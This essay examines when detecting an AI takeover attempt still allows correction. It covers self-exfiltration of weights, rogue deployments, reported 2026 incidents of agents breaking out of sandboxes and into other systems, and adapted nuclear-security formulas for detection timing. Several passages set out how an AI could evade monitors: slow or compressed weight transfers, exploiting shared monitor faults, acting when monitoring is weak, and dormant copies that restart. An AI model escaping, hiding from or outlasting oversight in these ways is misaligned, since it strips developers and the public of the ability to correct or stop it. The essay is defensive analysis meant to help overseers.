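# Points of no return in an AI takeover after which detection no longer allows correction

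## When noticing a takeover attempt still helps

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems come to run human affairs and people can no longer stop them. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he offered a test for whether a takeover has happened. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), a US president who wanted to stop the systems after a takeover would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

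An AI system attempting a takeover would have to proceed in steps, and many of those steps would leave signs that somebody could notice. Noticing early is very useful because the developer can still switch the system off or change it. If, after some later step, the developer can no longer do either, detection does little more than inform people of what is happening. That step is the point of no return, and researchers disagree about which one it is.

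### What a developer can do while it holds every copy

An AI model is stored as a set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to input. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. This hardware, mostly specialized chips in data centers, is usually called compute. One set of weights can run as thousands of identically trained copies at once, each with its own task.

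An AI agent is the same kind of model as a plain chatbot, which only produces text, but it also has a goal and tools that let it act, such as a web browser, a way to run code, or passwords for other services. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains that an agent picks a step, looks at the result and decides what to do next. In the same article, Loris Degioanni, the technology chief of the security company Sysdig, points out that an agent's autonomy always starts with something a human gives it.

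An AI agent needs weights, compute and permissions to act. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells customers only the model's outputs controls all three. It can stop the running processes, after which the model does nothing, and it can revoke the model's passwords and network access. It can also retrain the weights or restore an older version, and every copy it starts afterwards will use the retrained or restored weights. These are all forms of correction, which means any measure that restores control over an AI system.

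After a model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed environment for running software) on September 20, 2026, OpenAI paused the model until it could fix the problem, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *What Also Happened*. OpenAI also scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests showed the model going beyond the scope of its tasks and acting without authorization. OpenAI did not need the model's agreement for either decision, and neither left a copy running where OpenAI could not reach it.

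Retraining is the least dependable of these tools. Christiano and Wiblin note that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Shutting a model down doesn't have this weakness, so a developer can be more confident of stopping a model it holds than of reforming it. But both measures affect only the copies the developer holds. A copy on someone else's machines keeps running after the developer shuts down its own, and retraining the developer's copy doesn't change it. Developers who publish their weights lose the ability to stop or retrain every copy as soon as they release them, even if the model has done nothing wrong.

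### Succeeding once and catching once

There are two common ways to describe the contest between a power-seeking AI and the people overseeing it, and they lead to opposite expectations.

On one view, defenders have to stop every takeover attempt because a single success is permanent. The AI can try many times and from many copies, and a failure that nobody notices does not set it back. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the attempts continue. People who hold this view add that defenders cannot fully test their methods in advance, since methods that worked against weaker systems have to work the first time against one that could take over.

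On the other description, the defender needs to catch the AI only once. Redwood Research studies how to get safe work out of models that may be untrustworthy. Its post *Catching AIs red-handed* argues that once a developer catches its models trying to escape, it knows for sure that they are working against its safety measures, and the models' prospects get much worse. Redwood's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares the situation with espionage, using "schemer" to mean a model that hides its aims while working against its developer. Catching a schemer just once might help enormously, whereas catching one spy may leave the others in place. Part of the reason must be that copies of a model share the same weights, while spies are different people. What one copy does is therefore evidence about all of them, and a correction to the weights reaches every copy the developer runs from then on.

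Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 9% chance of being caught, and a 90% chance of failing unnoticed, after which the AI tries again. If one catch ends the whole series, the chance that the AI succeeds before it is caught is at most 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, however often it tries. If nothing stopped the attempts, the same 1% chance would make eventual success almost certain.

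The catch-once argument assumes that detection comes while correction is still possible, though its supporters seldom spell this out. Suppose that two thirds of the defender's catches come too late, when the system is already beyond reach. Those attempts now count as successes, so each attempt has a 7% chance of success and a 3% chance of a useful catch. The AI then wins the series with a probability of up to 70%, even though the defender notices just as many attempts as before. Redwood's wording does contain the assumption, since the post is about catching models that are *trying* to escape and uses "escape" as shorthand for outcomes that are difficult to reverse. A developer that discovers a completed escape learns the same fact about its models as one that catches an attempt, but may no longer be able to act on it.

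The defender needs to detect the takeover attempt early enough to finish responding before the point of no return.

### Losing control before losing

The point of no return is the step after which detection no longer lets the defender restore control with the means available. It is defined by the loss of the ability to correct, not by a visible defeat such as a military loss or a blackout. Where it falls depends on the defender as much as on the AI, so the same act by the same system may be irreversible for one defender and a minor problem for another. A company that can get a cloud provider to cut off a customer within the hour has means that another company lacks, and a government that can order data centers offline has even more.

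Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a post published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, in October 2020, argues that people planning careers in AI safety should focus on the date when they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. Some of them had assumed they had until AI was firmly in charge, but Kokotajlo argued that this date could come years earlier. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its developers intend), other groups are about to build their own version, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. The takeover might still be years away, but Kokotajlo writes that "it's already game over."

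Neither of his other two examples involves an escape. In one, many weak AI systems spread through the economy, and so much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the other, persuasion tools have so damaged public reasoning that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo's concept is wider than the one defined above because it covers the loss of influence over the whole course of AI development, whatever the cause. The gap between the loss and the defeat still applies to the narrower concept. So does his closing caveat that influence might drain away over several years rather than vanish on one day. Describing the loss as a "step" is therefore a simplification, and a poor one for some routes to takeover.

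A story in Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, from December 2026, is one of those that fit the idea of a point of no return poorly. The AI waits and behaves like today's systems. Its developer releases it after a few extra weeks of safety work, and in time it does most human jobs and advises the people who still have one. It gains control at some point that no one could date. Some researchers report worrying signs before the release, while the developer still holds every copy, but nobody acts on them. This is a different failure from detecting the problem too late.

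Official and academic definitions of "loss of control" are looser. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI used the term in September 2026 for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Either condition could be temporary. A scheme by Charlotte Stix and coauthors, which Uuk and colleagues summarize, is more useful here. It separates severity (how many people an incident affects and how badly) from persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). "Bounded" loss of control is severe but easy to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is severe and hard to interrupt. A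 point of no return depends only on persistence. A hidden copy of an AI sitting idle on a server has harmed nobody, but it may already be past that point if no one can find it or cut it off.

### From the alarm to the last copy

"Detection" often refers to a series of steps, more than one of which can fail. Someone has to notice a sign, and someone has to verify it by ruling out a software fault, a human intruder or a false alarm. A person with the authority to act then has to decide what to do. Next, the defender has to contain the system so that it can no longer act or spread, and may then remove it by deleting every copy. The response time runs from the first alarm to effective action, so verifying and deciding use up part of it before containment begins.

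Noticing can fail on its own. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which means that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. But a takeover can also pass a point of no return while people are still able to notice it, if one of the later stages fails.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano described a case in which companies could notice a problem but not act on it. A foreign government steals the weights of a very powerful model while AI progress is at its fastest. The American companies can still watch their own models, but according to Patel's summary of the interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), they could no longer slow down even if they saw those models going off the rails, presumably because the thief would carry on without them. Their off switches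 would still work, but a theft by humans would keep the companies from using them. In the part of the interview that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano doubts that today's institutions are mature enough either to notice such trouble or to respond properly, which he rightly lists as separate problems.

An AI could also attack verification. In one of the Toronto lectures, which Gibbs (2026) covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano imagined a government taking drastic action to shut an AI down while the AI spreads confusion about what is happening. A person on the street could not tell whether the AI was the problem or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI. Everyone in this scenario has noticed something, but they cannot agree on what it is, and the hours they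 spend on the question add to the response time.

A defender who has contained a system may never find every copy, and may not need to if the remaining copies have no hardware to run on or no way to reach anyone. But containing a system in one place can leave it active in another. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, locked out OpenAI's intruding agents in July 2026, the agents carried on inside OpenAI's own systems for six days. Uuk and colleagues warn that after release the most severe incidents may not be "detectable, attributable, or recoverable from." These correspond to failures in noticing the incident, in verifying it, and in any step after the decision to act.

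Because the definition depends on which means are available, defenders can delay the point of no return by preparing. Christiano's advice to slow AI development now fits this reasoning. He said in Toronto that our "brakes are not good enough," and he would use the time to build the ability to slow down later.

### The candidate steps

The steps that various authors have in mind run roughly in this order:

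1. The agent breaks out of a test environment, getting past the barriers its developer put around it.
2. It breaks into other systems, using technical means or trickery to enter computers that belong to somebody else.
3. It copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control, which is self-exfiltration.
4. A copy starts running on independent compute, meaning computers on which it can work without its developer's knowledge or consent.
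5. It spreads to many hosts by setting up working copies on new machines without human help, so that the loss of any one of them costs it little.
6. Agents capture the developer's own systems, including the ones the developer would use to watch and correct them.
7. The AI gains hard power, such as weapons, robots or control of vital infrastructure, and can resist people who know exactly what it is doing.

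In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, written for general readers in October 2026 after months of headlines about AI "going rogue," Sourbut (2026) divides the early part of this list into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. The first two had already happened by then. He still called the other two hypothetical, though perhaps nearby. Full escape corresponds to the copying and independent running of weights, and insider infiltration comes closest to capturing the developer's systems. Sourbut warns that without such distinctions, people may overreact to some events and dismiss others.

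Breaking in and breaking out are also independent. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* (August 2026) points out that, of the incidents known by then, only the attack on Hugging Face involved a breakout. In the others, the testers had given the models internet access, by mistake or on purpose, and the models then attacked outside targets.

In both cases, the model's weights stay on its developer's compute. An agent that breaks into a distant server can run commands there, but the model generating those commands still runs where the developer can stop it. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* lists what an agent would need to end that dependence permanently: income, money in a wallet whose keys it holds, compute it buys for itself, and the ability to replicate. The agents of July 2026 had none of these. They took over machines that other people paid for, and OpenAI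 began shutting down their runs when its monitoring finally flagged them.

A takeover also does not have to follow the list from top to bottom. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses the term rogue deployment for AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission, and describes external and internal types. In an external rogue deployment, the weights leave the data center and run on hardware the developer does not control, and further training removes their safety behavior. In an internal one, the agents run on the developer's own compute, so they can skip self-exfiltration, outside hosts and replication. An AI that waits for people to deploy it everywhere does not need to commit any crime until the end of the takeover.

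There is some disagreement about whether capturing the developer's systems is still hypothetical. According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that the agents behind the July attack had taken control of a big chunk of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Sourbut's label is consistent with Russell's description if the label refers to lasting capture, because this capture did not last.

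On this evidence, neither a breakout nor a break-in is in itself a point of no return, at least for the systems of 2026. Both have happened, and the developer could still pause the model or stop its runs afterwards. They matter because a break-in can lead to stolen compute, and because something may survive the cleanup. In August 2026 Redwood Research warned that unsanctioned coordination among present-day agents could leave "a lasting rogue foothold inside the AI company" for later and more capable models to use. The serious dispute begins with self-exfiltration, the first step on the list that can put a working copy where the developer cannot shut it down.

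## How to count the detections that come in time

Since the 1970s, designers of nuclear site security have estimated how often an alarm comes early enough to be useful, and most of their method also applies to AI systems.

### The critical detection point

An intruder who wants to sabotage a nuclear plant has to get past fences, doors and walls, and the guards need time to arrive after an alarm. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) explains that the response must take less time than the intruder still needs after the first detection. Designers call this the principle of timely detection. The critical detection point is the last detection point on the intruder's path where the guards can still respond in time. If the intruder is first detected beyond it, the guards will arrive too late, even if the sensors there work perfectly.

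Much of this method comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, which gives the probability that guards will interrupt a particular sequence of actions in time. It was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. A triggered sensor counts as an alarm only if the message reaches the guards, so *EASI Model*, an appendix to Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook on physical protection, calculates the probability of an alarm by multiplying the probability of detection by the probability that the message gets through.

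Sandia National Laboratories' course text *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) gives the example of an intruder who wants to destroy a pump. Detection happens at the end of each action, and the guards take 120 seconds to respond.

| Action | Time it takes | Chance of detection | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 6 s | 10% | 308 s |
| Get through the outer door | 84 s | 60% | 224 s |
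| Get through the wall | 120 s | 70% | 104 s |
| Get through the inner door | 84 s | 90% | 20 s |
| Destroy the pump | 20 s | 100% | 0 s |

The outer door is the critical detection point, since an alarm there leaves the guards 224 seconds and an alarm at the wall leaves only 104. The intruder gets past both the fence and the outer door undetected with a probability of 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, so the guards stop the attack 64% of the time. They find out about the other attacks too, because a destroyed pump is obvious, but too late to stop them.

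A faster response can help as much as a better sensor. If the guards in this example needed 40 seconds instead of 120, detection at the wall would come in time and their chance would rise to 89%, with no new equipment. An exercise in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) shows the same effect at a reactor building. Cutting the response from 146 to 90 seconds raised the probability of interruption from 54% to 88%, and obstacles that added two minutes of delay around the plutonium raised it to 99%. Adding another fence sensor after that made no visible difference.

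Guards can arrive too late because detection was late, the obstacles were too weak or the response was slow. Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010) therefore recommends placing detectors near the perimeter and obstacles near the target, so that the obstacles delay an intruder after detection. An AI developer following this advice would watch closely for the first small irregularities in an agent's behavior and slow down the agent's last necessary steps, such as moving the weights out.

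Designers also assume that the intruder understands this. In the 2007 course text, an intruder tries to avoid detection until the critical point and then hurries, so most signs of the intrusion appear too late to help. An AI system that knew its developer's response time would have the same reason to be careful only until that point, so an attempt may leave many signs but few that appear in time to be useful.

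### Where an AI system differs from an intruder on foot

Security engineers can measure how long a person with a drill takes to get through a particular wall, but nobody has comparable measurements for software. An AI agent might spend weeks looking for a password and then need only a few seconds to use it, and many copies of the agent can work on different routes at once. Defenders have to build in any delay themselves, for example with a slow outbound connection or a rule that a person must approve certain actions.

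The agent is also usually inside already, so it resembles a dishonest employee more than a burglar. Sandia National Laboratories calls insiders generally formidable adversaries, whose knowledge, access and authority let them bypass parts of the protection. The course analyzed insiders by hand, on worksheets, and used computer models only for outsiders. When Sandia researchers tried to extend the method to computer systems, they began with the narrower problem of sites where computers control the physical security equipment. Gordon and Wyss (2005) compared two ways of assessing such sites, using the same probabilities of detection and interruption.

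A site's score is the score of its weakest path, since designers assume that an intruder will find it. Under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance, a design is inadequate if the guards' chance of success on the most vulnerable path is too low. AI developers also have several paths to consider. A sabotage risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists self-exfiltration and a lasting rogue deployment inside the company as separate pathways. Limits on outbound data would not stop a rogue internal deployment, because the weights never leave the company.

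The biggest difference is that people disagree about which step in an AI takeover is the point of no return, whereas everyone agrees that the pump is the target and that the guards have failed once it is destroyed. Choosing a different step as the point of no return changes the time left at every earlier step, and therefore how many detections come in time.

### The formula, with illustrative numbers

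Let *p* be the chance of detecting the system at a given step, *T* the time left at that step before the point of no return, and *R* the response time. Then:

**Chance of stopping the attempt = 1 − the product of (1 − *p*) over all steps where *T* is greater than *R***

Each factor (1 − *p*) is the chance of missing the system at one step. The product of these factors is the chance of missing it at every step that counts, and 1 minus that product is the chance of detecting it at least once in time.

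The formula generously assumes that the detectors are independent, so a miss at one step does not make a miss at the next more likely, and that a response that begins in time will work. To account for responses that fail, physical security engineers multiply the result by a separate probability of neutralization, the chance that the guards win once they arrive. Aragon describes that probability as very difficult to measure. For an AI system, it would be the chance that revoking access or shutting down machines contains the system.

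Suppose an attempt has six steps and the defender has a 30% chance of noticing each one. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Calculation | Chance of stopping the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| All six detections would be timely, and the defender acts on every alarm | 1 − 0.7⁶ | 88% |
| The response is slow, so only the first two steps leave enough time | 1 − 0.7² | 51% |
| All six count, but half the alarms lead to no action | 1 − 0.85⁶ | 62% |
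| All six count, but there is a 40% chance that one shared fault blinds every detector | 0.6 × (1 − 0.7⁶) | 53% |
| All three problems occur together | 0.6 × (1 − 0.85²) | 17% |

With the slow response, the defender's chance would still be 51% even if the last four detectors were perfect. Doubling the detection rate at the first two steps would raise it to 84%, almost as much as would a response fast enough to act in time on a detection at any of the six steps.

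The 62% for ignored alarms assumes that the defender decides separately about each alarm, which may be too optimistic. A company might instead habitually dismiss a certain kind of alert as noise. If there is a 50% chance that it has such a habit and would ignore all six alarms, the defender's chance falls to half of 88%, or 44%.

Most alarms are false, so companies have an understandable reason to ignore them. An IAEA handbook on protection equipment defines the probability of detection as the probability of sensing something multiplied by the probability of assessing it correctly. One of its remedies for false alarms is to require two different sensors to agree before an alarm sounds. This makes the pair less likely to sense a real intruder than either sensor alone. A developer that requires two monitoring systems to agree before it wakes an engineer likewise reduces false alarms but also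 its chance of detecting a real problem.

### When one fault blinds every detector

A fault shared by the detectors limits the defender's chance of success, however many detectors there are. If the chance of such a fault is 40%, the defender's chance of success can't exceed 60%. Doubling the number of steps from six to twelve raises it only from 53% to 59%. Halving the chance of the fault, with six steps, raises it from 53% to 71%.

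Nuclear security guidance addresses this problem in two ways. The IAEA handbook recommends overlapping sensors based on different technologies, so that an intruder cannot defeat several of them with one method. The agency's evaluation guidance suggests testing what happens when an attacker has compromised the alarm lines and the control room receives false data, because guards can then see no alarm even if every sensor is working.

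AI developers have already had single faults that disabled a whole safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems to one misconfigured test environment, which gave the models internet access. The Next Web's headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault in a different safeguard, unrelated to takeover attempts, that illustrates why independence matters. A filter with a small, independent chance of catching misuse in each conversation would almost certainly catch some in 133 million conversations, but it would catch none if a single fault switched it off for all of them.

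Using AI to monitor AI may introduce a less visible fault. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, or was trained similarly, whatever causes the model to misbehave might also cause the monitor to fail to raise an alarm. An AI could also deliberately make monitors fail together by taking control of the systems that collect their alarms.

### How long the weights take to leave

For self-exfiltration, at least the duration of the last step is easy to estimate, because that step is the transfer of a large file, the model's weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around one terabyte.

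A one-terabyte file takes about 28 hours to transfer at 10 megabytes a second and about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. Suppose that the point of no return is when the last of the file arrives, that an incomplete copy is useless, and that the developer needs two hours from the first alarm to cut the connection. At the slower speed, an alarm in roughly the first 26 hours, or 93% of the transfer, comes in time. At the faster speed, even an alarm at the first byte is too late. The same is true at any speed above about 139 megabytes a second, because the transfer then takes less than two hours.

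The two hours assume that people have to look at the alarm and make a decision. A system that cuts the connection automatically could respond within seconds, so it could interrupt most of the fast transfer too. But automatic blocking also interrupts legitimate traffic, which gives companies a reason to set the threshold high or grant exceptions.

An AI could also shorten the slow transfer by compressing the weights. If it compressed them to a tenth of their size, the transfer would take 2.8 hours, and the developer would have about 47 minutes in which an alarm would still be timely. Sending the uncompressed file over ten connections, each limited to 10 megabytes a second, would take just as long, so a limit has to apply to the total. The AI could instead try to avoid notice by sending the data very slowly. At 1 megabyte a second, the transfer would take more than eleven days, which would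 give the developer far more time but may make each hour of traffic look more ordinary.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes a defense based on this idea. It announces "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which limit how fast data can flow out of the environments that hold the weights. If monitoring picks up unusual traffic, security systems can block it. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems. The limits were not yet that low, and the announcement gives no figure for them, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for a real Claude model.

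The longer report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the limits experimental and describes them as a step toward keeping the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. It also says that this level of security was not designed to stop some attackers, including sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic had human employees in mind, but an AI agent working on those systems would have similar access.

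Progress toward isolation has been uneven. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype, mostly to find out how much such security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future." OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the Financial Times.

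These measures mostly increase *T*, the time left. They have less effect on *p*, the chance of noticing anything, which depends on what the developer watches. Anthropic has set January 2027 as its target for moving toward what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI systems to search them for trouble. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that one monitor that reviews activity after the fact did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. That monitor's *p* is zero for activity it doesn't cover.

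### What changes when the AI can try again

The discussion so far covers a single attempt, but the earlier example of an AI that keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught can be generalized.

Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that it ends in a timely catch, which stops the series. The AI succeeds on its *n*th attempt if the previous *n* − 1 all failed unnoticed, which has a probability of (1 − *s* − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *s*. Adding this up over every possible *n* gives the chance of eventual success:

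***s* / (*s* + *c*)**

Unnoticed failures don't change the AI's overall chance of success, because they only delay the outcome. If the AI has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt (*s*) and a 10% chance of being caught in time (*c*), it eventually succeeds 17% of the time. If *c* falls to 5%, that rises to 29%. Only the ratio of *c* to *s* matters, so doubling the AI's chance of success on each attempt would help it exactly as much as halving the developer's chance of catching it in time.

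The 29% applies only if the attempts that the defender no longer catches in time still fail for other reasons. If they succeed instead, as the late catches did in the earlier example, *s* becomes 7% and the AI wins 58% of the time.

A catch must also end the series. A developer might stop the agent it caught, fix the security hole it used and then start the same model again. If only half of all catches lead to a more lasting response, the effective value of *c* is again 5% and the AI's chance is 29%. The advantage of needing only one catch therefore depends on what the developer is willing to do afterwards, including giving up a valuable model.

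Shared faults become more dangerous over a series of attempts if they last. Take the original 2% and 10%, and suppose there is a 40% chance that a permanent blind spot hides every attempt. If the blind spot exists, the AI can keep trying until it succeeds. Its overall chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 17%, or 50%. If the fault instead came and went at random, with a fresh 40% chance on each attempt, *c* would fall to 6% and the AI would succeed only 25% of the time. A developer can therefore benefit from changing its monitoring from time to time, even if the new version is no better on average, because it might not have the same fault.

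These results treat *s* and *c* as constant, but both will soon change as new models become more capable and developers learn from the attempts they catch. The AI can also choose when to act. If it waits for a moment when monitoring is weak, the average detection rate overstates the developer's chance of catching it.

### What nobody has measured

Most of the inputs to these formulas are guesses. Even in physical security, the IAEA handbook says that nobody can assign a sensor a fixed probability of detection, even if its manufacturer quotes one, because the figure depends on the installation, the conditions and sometimes the intruder's abilities. Sites estimate it by staging intrusions, and use expert judgment where they have no test data. AI developers can stage attempts too, but a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test. Nobody has measured *p* for a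 capable AI system that is seriously trying to avoid notice inside its developer's working systems.

No one has measured how often one fault would make several of a developer's detectors fail at once, or how likely a real takeover attempt is to succeed. The time left after an escape is also unknown, because it depends on how quickly a copy could find hardware, spread and become impossible to remove. Response times are the best-documented input, because the incidents of 2026 provide some real examples of delays. The time before the first alarm can matter even more. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, one of Anthropic's incidents went undetected for roughly three months.

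Barnett, writing about governments' ability to restrain AI development, argues that there are no clear points of no return and that people may learn of a threshold only after crossing it. If this also holds for individual takeover attempts, defenders will not know *T* during an attempt and will have to plan for a short *T*.

People who disagree about the point of no return are in effect disagreeing about these inputs. If copying the weights out is the decisive step, *T* reaches zero when the transfer ends, and every later detection comes too late. Someone who believes this must assume that an escaped copy can quickly find somewhere to run and can make itself safe before anyone finds and stops it. Few detections then come in time, and their number depends almost entirely on the developer.

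Those who think an escaped system can still be beaten put the point of no return much later, so they also count detections by cloud providers, banks and governments. These detections count only if *p* stays reasonably high after the system escapes and several organizations can respond together faster than the copies spread. In this view's favor, outside detectors are less likely to share a fault with the developer's own detectors.

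If capturing the AI company's own systems is the decisive step, the main worry is a shared fault that makes all the developer's detectors fail together. Detections before the capture count as usual. After it, the chance of such a failure is close to 100%. Treating the capture as decisive also means assuming that nobody outside the company would notice in time.

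## The view that copying the weights out is the point of no return

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the case for this view in 2023, when even the best models were still poor at the skills needed to escape. In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, he argued that anyone worried about models with the wrong goals should mainly ask whether a model can steal its own weights by copying them to a server its owner doesn't control.

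Leike divides AI models into those you control and those you don't, and his rule of thumb is that you control the models running on your own servers. A model you control can still cause harm, but you can stop it once you notice the harm, which limits further harm.

If the model is running on somebody else's server, its owner has to ask whoever runs that server for help, and they may be slow or refuse. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Leike's judgment that exfiltration is "likely impossible to reverse," because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down.

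Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In May 2026, Futurism quoted him as saying that we are quickly approaching the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI," since it could copy its weights to thousands of computers around the world.

### One owner before, many copies after

The argument has five steps:

1. Before the escape, one owner holds every copy, so a single detection can lead to a correction that reaches all of them.
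2. After the escape, defenders have to find each copy separately, on machines that belong to other people.
3. Shutting down, retraining or retiring the original does nothing to the copies outside.
4. Any copy that survives can make more.
5. Nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, so defenders never know when they can stop looking.

If this view is right, defenders need to catch the AI only once before it escapes, but afterward they have to find every copy, because the AI needs only one to survive. If a search has a 99% chance of finding any given copy, it will find all of ten copies 90% of the time and all of a hundred copies 37% of the time. With a thousand copies, it will find them all about once in 23,000 tries. These figures assume that each copy is found or missed independently of the others. In practice, defenders would learn what to look for from the copies they found, but a search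 that can't detect one way of hiding would miss every copy hidden that way.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade paper that Ladish co-wrote, makes the same point about agents that copy themselves from machine to machine, saying that such a population has "no single off switch." In the Cognitive Revolution interview *All Compute Is Food*, Ladish addressed the common question of how dangerous something can be if you can unplug it. He thought the question was fair, but answered that people may not know where an AI with superhuman hacking skills is running, or it may be on a million computers, and they might then have to shut down the internet to stop it. He called that "maybe doable," but terrifying.

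An escape would also make the AI harder to monitor. Inside the company, monitors can read a model's written reasoning, and Ladish expects a scheming model to seek a place to plan where nobody reads its reasoning. He thinks a few thousand unmonitored copies might be able to work out how to hack back into an AI company and take it over. So even if later detection could still help, it would be unlikely to come from the developer's own monitors.

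### Nobody can prove that the last copy is gone

Developers would struggle to prove that they had deleted a model even if it had never escaped, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem." Barnett explains that training a frontier model puts many copies of the weights on different chips, and that developers save numerous earlier versions. Tamper-proof logs might not be enough to prove deletion, because someone could still extract the weights through a side channel, such as the power a chip draws. The developer could do this far more easily than an outsider.

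Regulators have had to rely on companies' word that they have deleted their models. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, describes a 2021 US order against Everalbum, the company behind the photo app Ever. The Federal Trade Commission gave Everalbum ninety days to delete face data it had created without users' consent and any models it had developed from users' biometric information. The company then had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. A sworn statement may be enough when a company knows where its copies are and fears prosecution, but nobody could honestly swear that all the copies an AI had made of itself were gone. *The Law of Stop* adds that further training can make a descendant of the original model hard to recognize, so a searcher might find one without realizing it.

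Privacy specialists take much the same view as Leike. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which discusses European guidelines on anonymizing personal data, treats any release of weights as irreversible, even to a single known partner.

The problem of proof came up in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A LessWrong post, *But have the weights left the server*, demanded that OpenAI show that no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer, though it conceded that such a copy didn't seem very likely. Several commenters agreed that it was unlikely, because the machines that hold a model's weights are usually separate from those on which an agent runs its code, and are much better guarded. Others replied that OpenAI had failed to notice the escape for days, that somebody might have tampered with the logs, and that OpenAI was relying heavily on AI to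 investigate.

OpenAI could at least search the records of its own outgoing traffic for an answer. If the weights had been copied out, the question would have covered every suitable computer in the world.

One commenter described how an agent could escape without copying its weights. It could copy out its harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions) and use stolen passwords to keep calling the model on OpenAI's servers. But OpenAI could still shut off that model, which is why people who hold this view treat copying the weights as the decisive step.

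### Copies that wait and copies that people run

Defenders might tolerate an undiscovered copy that has no hardware to run on. But the measures that keep it idle could be expensive, and people will eventually want to lift them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting them before eliminating the threat brings back the original problem.

Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects signs that the emergency measures are being relaxed, it restarts the AI, which can then learn from its failed attempt. He admits that the AI would run extremely slowly this way. The surest defense would be to leave some of the measures in place indefinitely or to replace the affected networks and computers. He doubts that anyone would do this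 unless the damage had already been close to existential.

An escaped model may not have to find its own hardware, because people might run it for their own reasons. Leike mentioned criminals who steal it again and paying customers who misuse it. In the blog post *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Goedecke suggests that an AI could publish its own weights and let people adopt it. People might then keep running it because it is a good coding agent. He advises caution if a powerful model appears from a lab nobody has heard of.

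The copied model's users would supply the chips and electricity, and most would not know they were helping it escape. A government trying to remove the copies would have to take a useful product away from people who had done nothing wrong, and some of them would probably keep a backup.

### What Barnett's case about governments adds

Barnett gives the most systematic recent support for this view, although his question is whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided to. He lists fifteen developments that could remove this ability and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

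| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an autonomous model; continued progress in algorithms; new paradigms, including models that gain ability by running for longer |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
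| Reversible | Subverted chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

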